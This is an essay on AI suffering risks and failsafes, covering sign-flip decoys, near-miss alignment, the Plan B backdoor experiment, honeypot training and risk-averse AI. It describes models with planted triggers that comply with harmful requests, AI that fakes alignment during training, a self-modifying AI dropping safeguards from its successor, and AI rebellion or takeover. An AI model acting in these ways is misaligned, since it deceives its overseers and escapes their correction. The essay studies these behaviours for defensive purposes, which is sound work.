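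Yudkowsky considered building in such a decoy deliberately. The AI would maximize U = V + W, where W makes a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it the worst thing that could exist. If the sign of U were reversed, the AI would fill the universe with these papers, and an extortionist would threaten to print them. Each additional sheet has to lower U further, because otherwise a reversed AI would print one and use all its other resources to minimize V.

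Yudkowsky thought the decoy would fail because a self-modifying AI would remove it. Nobody would print the papers unless an AI's goal mentioned them, so the AI would see that W was the only likely cause of the event W penalizes. The best way to prevent the printing would be to leave W out of its successor's goal. The successor's goal would then be V alone, and a single sign flip would turn it into −V.

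A more elaborate decoy would use an event that people do not care about but that is likely to happen at least once anyway. The AI would have less reason to delete W, because deleting it would not prevent the event. But the makers would have to set W's weight carefully. If the weight is too high, the AI will neglect V to prevent the event, and if it is too low, a reversed AI will still prefer to make people suffer.

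Yudkowsky preferred never to give an early AI a complete account of human values, and above all to leave out what people consider worse than death. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects in general, except those its operators had approved. If its goal were reversed, the AI might still kill everyone, but the goal would not contain the information needed to pick out anything worse.

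He did not think people could keep the same distance from ordinary catastrophe. An AI powerful enough to save the world is always close to one that would destroy it, just as a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is close to one that gives −34, so people can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. Fates worse than death are a much smaller set of outcomes, so he thought designers could stay well away from them.

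This would rule out having an early AI learn all human values. Yudkowsky saw a possible exception for an AI that learns from examples labeled by people, if those people give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". He warned that some errors might let the AI work out V anyway.

Reader comments below Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* raise two objections. An AI that treats death and fates worse than death alike would have no preference between them if it had to choose, and it would refuse to help a severely ill person who was begging to die. These objections are fair, but operators could make some of these choices themselves, and the drawbacks must be weighed against the danger of an AI that knows exactly what the worst outcome is.

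The other reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that with being in pain. The reader asked whether the AI should never produce this information, whether it should not be allowed to store it, or whether the problem was still open.

Language models make this objection harder to answer, because their training text describes in detail what people fear more than death. Developers cannot realistically keep this information out of the models, but they might keep it out of the goal, for example by giving all terrible outcomes the same low score in training. A reversed reward would then not favor torture over death, even though the model would still contain information about which one people fear more.

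Hyperexistential separation also conflicts with Gloor's view that an AI needs an explicit preference against suffering. An AI that cannot represent anything worse than death has no such preference, so its makers would have to rely on the limits on its tasks and side effects to stop it from creating workers that suffer. If those limits failed while the AI kept expanding, it could still cause suffering through indifference, even though the separation had removed the danger of a reversed sign.

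## Is separate work on the worst failures needed, and can it succeed?

Few people have responded directly to Gloor's 2016 report. Most of the relevant criticism concerns assumptions it shares with other work on s-risks, and some comes from people who do that work. The most basic objection is that ordinary alignment research may already be enough.

### Does ordinary alignment work already prevent s-risks?

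Sotala and Gloor wrote in 2017 that some of the work on making superintelligent AI safe would also help prevent s-risks. Gloor explained why in 2018. An AI that cared about suffering might still run simulations and worker programs, but unlike an indifferent AI, it would give up some efficiency to spare them pain. For example, it might use fewer or coarser simulations, or design its robots to be happy most of the time.

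That is an argument for successful alignment. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that partial success can be worse than complete failure. He compares the risk of such a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between. If nobody did alignment research, AI might pursue something like paperclips, and the risk of a near miss would be about zero because nobody had tried to give it human values. Perfect research would also bring the risk to zero. Whether a little more research raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the peak humanity is on.

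Tomasik also gives an everyday example. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, an aide asked Hillary Clinton's IT staff about a suspicious email to the campaign's chairman. One of them, Charles Delavan, replied that it was "legitimate", but later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake helped hackers get into the chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

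The curve leaves out the suffering that uncontrolled AI would cause. Tomasik notes that an AI that fills space with mentally ill minds might still know to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate them whenever that was useful. He has no firm opinion on which is worse overall.

A simple invented model shows how much this matters. Suppose alignment takes two steps, each with a chance q of succeeding: aiming the AI at something close to human values, and then getting the details right. If the first step fails, the result is an uncontrolled AI that causes suffering u. If only the second fails, the result is a near miss that causes suffering n. If both succeed, there is no suffering. The expected suffering is then

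S(q) = (1 − q)(u + nq)

The chance of a near miss, q(1 − q), peaks at q = 0.5. If near misses are worse than uncontrolled AI, total suffering peaks earlier, at q = (n − u)/2n. Otherwise, it never rises. If near misses are ten times as bad, the peak is at 0.45, and suffering falls below its starting level only once q exceeds 0.9. Between those two values, extra research reduces suffering but still leaves more of it than if nobody had ever tried.

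The effect of extra alignment research therefore depends on how well AI would be aligned without it. Gloor pointed out in 2023 that AI companies would keep trying to align their systems even if every altruistically motivated researcher stopped. Some safety researchers go further and expect developers to have little trouble getting an AI to pursue roughly human goals, in which case more precise alignment should mostly help. In the model, more alignment work reduces suffering if companies would reach q = 0.6 by themselves. But the model treats all near misses as equally bad, and more precise alignment could replace mild ones with severe ones. If a sign error makes an AI pursue the opposite of its intended goals, the outcome is worse the more precisely its makers have specified their values.

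Tomasik makes a rough calculation about this danger. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI with a correct aversion to suffering could remove at most that millionth, but the same AI with a flipped sign would produce the maximum. If the chance of a flip is greater than one in a million, giving the AI this aversion does more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. He lists safeguards against a flip, such as error-correcting memory and separate teams that specify the goal independently, but one in a million is still a demanding standard for a system that nobody has built.

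Changing the goal does not remove the problem, because different mistakes make different goals dangerous. An AI that valued only happiness would not seek to create suffering if the sign of its goal were flipped, but with the correct sign it might fill space with minds it wrongly believed to be happy. An AI that cared only about preventing suffering would have no reason to create those minds, but it would be catastrophic if the sign were flipped.

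In 2018 Gloor assessed alignment work from the standpoint of "downside-focused" moral views, which in practice mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely. He judged it roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers paid little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they paid close attention to them. He favored corrigible AI, which would give people more time to notice mistakes, and a limited first AI that could stabilize the world without needing a full account of human values.

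By 2023 Gloor was emphasizing how hard it is to tell whether more alignment work raises or lowers s-risk. He therefore thought targeted measures should matter more, and that people could combine them with alignment work so that the whole package lowers s-risk. This is reasonable if researchers can find targeted measures that clearly help, but some of Gloor's own proposals, such as an unambitious backup goal, could also backfire.

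### Can anyone predict such distant outcomes?

Gloor made much of the case for this objection himself. He wrote in 2023 that he and others had started with how bad s-risks would be, and only then looked for ways they might happen and ways to prevent them, rather than starting from a problem that looked solvable. He warned that this invites confirmation bias and a "winner's curse", in which the dangers that look worst are often the ones that researchers have overestimated most. Researchers also have to predict more than how people will build advanced AI, because the suffering would happen in a world that the AI had already transformed.

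He answers that agents keep pursuing their goals in many circumstances. A person who knows that a chess program plays to win can predict that it will beat a beginner without predicting any of its moves. Researchers might therefore influence the distant future by shaping the goals of the AI systems that will make decisions in it. Besides hyperexistential separation, Gloor suggested preventing malevolent tendencies and training early systems to reason only about the near term.

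He also wanted to avoid powerful AI with "little to lose". A paperclip maximizer would regard a human utopia as about as bad as an empty universe, because neither contains many paperclips. With nothing to protect, it might take reckless risks when bargaining with others.

For this to work, the goals have to last, but in 2018 Gloor considered the possibility that goals become harder to preserve as AI becomes more capable, which would leave the future to unstable motives or changing coalitions. He also acknowledged that researchers must be able to tell which features of an AI reliably go with more or less suffering. His paperclip protector shows how easily they could get this wrong, because its modest goal looks safe at first.

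Gloor thought it might be too early to design specific safeguards, and he asked alignment researchers to watch for when such safeguards become practical. He thus conceded much of the objection for the time being, but gave a reason to keep a few people working on the problem.

### If people can shape a misaligned AI, why not simply align it?

Julian Stastny, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, addressed this question in his February 2025 talk *Plan B* by considering an AI that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue its own goals later. Almost any long-term goal gives such an AI the same reason to behave well, so training does not determine which goal it has. It might want only paperclips, or it might also want to harm others. Developers might be able to remove the wish to harm others even if they cannot remove the desire for paperclips.

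Stastny also doubted that an AI could keep its hidden goals completely separate from the parts it uses to appear aligned. Training that changes the shared parts might also change the goals. Lying about preferences is risky when researchers are looking for lies, so the AI might hide only some of its goals and leave the others open to change. Finally, some goals are easy to satisfy together. For example, an AI that wants paperclips could make red ones to please someone who likes red things.

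These replies partly conflict with Gloor's answer about prediction. Stastny describes an AI whose goals training can still change, while Gloor's answer requires goals that persist for a very long time. They could both be right if goals are changeable during training and settle later, but then a fail-safe property would have to survive all the training that follows its introduction.

#### The Plan B experiment

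Stastny and his collaborators tested the idea by planting a fault in three open language models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small (about 22 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 32B. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when a secret trigger appeared. They then trained it further without the trigger, as developers unaware of the fault would. Each stage used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples.

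Standard safety training taught the models to prefer refusing a harmful request to answering it usefully. The Plan B version also taught them to prefer a useless or misleading answer to a useful one, while still ranking refusal highest. The researchers included harmless requests with helpful answers to keep the models from becoming useless across the board.

Before the second stage, another language model scored the answers to triggered harmful requests at about 7.5 out of 10 for usefulness. Standard safety training hardly changed that score. Plan B training greatly reduced the number of highly useful answers, though some remained, and the models did about as well as before on two general benchmarks. It also helped against some ways of getting around a model's safeguards without the planted trigger. The main side effect was that the models refused somewhat less often. The training partly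 teaches a model to imitate the preferred answer in each pair, so when a pair contained a useless and a useful answer to a harmful request, the model learned to give the useless answer instead of refusing. The additional answers were almost never useful, but Stastny wanted more thorough testing before any company adopted the method.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested testing whether any surprising training data would disrupt the fault, not just useless answers. The researchers replaced the useless answers with refusals in German. These disrupted the fault considerably, partly because the original refusals had all used the same stock sentence, which made a refusal in German very surprising. When the researchers replaced the original refusals with more varied ones written by another model, the German version had less effect and Plan B did better. Training on German refusals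 mostly made the models refuse more often, while Plan B mostly made their answers less useful.

This gives limited support to Stastny's reply, because training changed how a model misbehaved when the usual training could not stop it. But Stastny was unsure whether to call this a backup plan or a sign that more ambitious alignment could work, and one questioner thought it might as well be "Plan A". Stastny had not compared the training with standard methods for removing planted faults, and he expected that someone who repeatedly restored the fault could make a model resistant to Plan B. He said the paper would be published soon, but it does not seem to have appeared.

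#### Later experiments on safer failure

In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea as a defense against people who try to trick models into giving harmful answers. They wrote 5,000 "honeypots", answers that automated judges often flag as harmful but that would not help anyone do harm. One honeypot gives nonsensical advice about sending hate mail, such as looking for invisible stamps. On top of existing defenses, they gave models a slight preference for such answers, in case those defenses failed.

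*Training with Honeypots* tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 14B, according to its conference slides. On average, fewer attacks succeeded and the remaining harmful-looking answers were less useful, while performance on normal tasks held up. Successful attacks on Qwen 3 8B fell only slightly, but human raters found its answers less usable and often nonsensical. These findings support the Plan B result, although the threat was a person attacking the model, not a goal of the model's own.

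A fallback can also be hard to train even when the model has no hidden fault. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, rewarded success most, a safe fallback less and an error not at all. In a maze with an easily reached safe square as the fallback, an agent trained with a standard method ignored the square when it earned 0.1 of the reward for success, but quickly learned to go only there when it earned 0.3 or more. A new method avoided this collapse. On competition mathematics problems, it trained a language model to say when it did not know, which cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% while success fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

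The maze result is relevant to Gloor's backup goals because it shows that an AI can rank the outcomes correctly and still fail to use the fallback at the right times. But all of these tests are very far from s-risks. A model that gives useless instructions or reports that it cannot solve a problem has not taken control of anything, and none of the experiments measured whether an AI would avoid creating suffering minds.

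### Would risk-averse AI be safer?

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a failsafe that would act earlier, before an AI takes over. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they recommend training AI to value each additional resource less than the last, and then paying it to cooperate. A misaligned AI would then have something to lose by rebelling.

Consider an AI that values resources in direct proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To outbid rebellion, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill would prefer an AI whose utility from wealth of w dollars is roughly

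u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This value can never exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth only 1 to the AI. A 50% chance of it is worth 0.5. If the AI thinks people are 51% likely to keep their promise to pay, it will cooperate for about $394. In general, if p is its chance of winning and t is the chance that people pay, the necessary payment is 100 ln(t/(t − p)) dollars. At p = 0.9 and t = 0.91, the payment is still only about $451.

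Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, $394 is about 10 cents a day. An AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be an affordable wage for a superintelligent worker. But an AI that is too risk-averse might steal a small sum it is almost certain to get, instead of waiting for a larger payment.

No payment is enough if p is at least as large as t. An AI that is almost certain of winning would therefore rebel, as Forethought acknowledges. A reader of its newsletter objected that risk aversion would prevent the early, failed rebellions that could warn people of the danger. The reply there was that an AI paid to reveal its own misalignment would provide much the same warning without the damage.

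Researchers have so far tested only whether language models choose cautiously in hypothetical gambles. Zhang and colleagues trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested them on gambles with astronomically large prizes. One model with 8 billion parameters chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% afterward, which is still far too low for a dependable failsafe.

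In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, including Thornley, instead trained four models to behave like a character described in writing as risk-averse. When the researchers changed the form of the choices, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on gambles. On the two Gemma models, the direct methods did as well or better. All four models also became more inclined to choose smaller rewards that came sooner, so the training changed more than their attitude to risk.

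#### Does this conflict with Gloor's warning?

Diminishing returns are also what made Gloor's paperclip protector dangerous. The two claims are compatible, because Thornley and MacAskill consider whether an AI rebels, while Gloor considers what it does after it has won. But one can infer from them that the same trait could make a takeover less likely and its aftermath worse.

In the earlier invented example, the paperclip maximizer spends about 11% of its resources on security. Suppose a risk-averse AI in the same position has $100 million, values only what it does not spend on security, and has the utility function above. Its best choice is to keep about $3,150 and spend the rest on security, because more wealth would add almost nothing to its utility, while even a tiny improvement in its chance of keeping control would add more. In this example, diminishing returns lead the AI to use up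 nearly all its resources. A reader of the Forethought newsletter suggested that they would instead stop an AI from using up the world's resources to make sure it had finished its task.

If the computing done for security causes the suffering, the risk-averse AI would cause about nine times as much as the maximizer after taking over. Risk aversion would then reduce expected suffering only if it cut the chance of takeover by more than a factor of nine, for example from 45% to below 5%. Payments might achieve that if the AI seriously doubts it would win, but if it is nearly certain to win, they would achieve nothing and risk aversion would only increase the suffering after takeover. Thornley and MacAskill hope that weaker AIs will have helped to align such systems by the time they exist, so for Gloor's aim of avoiding the worst suffering, much depends on whether that help arrives in time.
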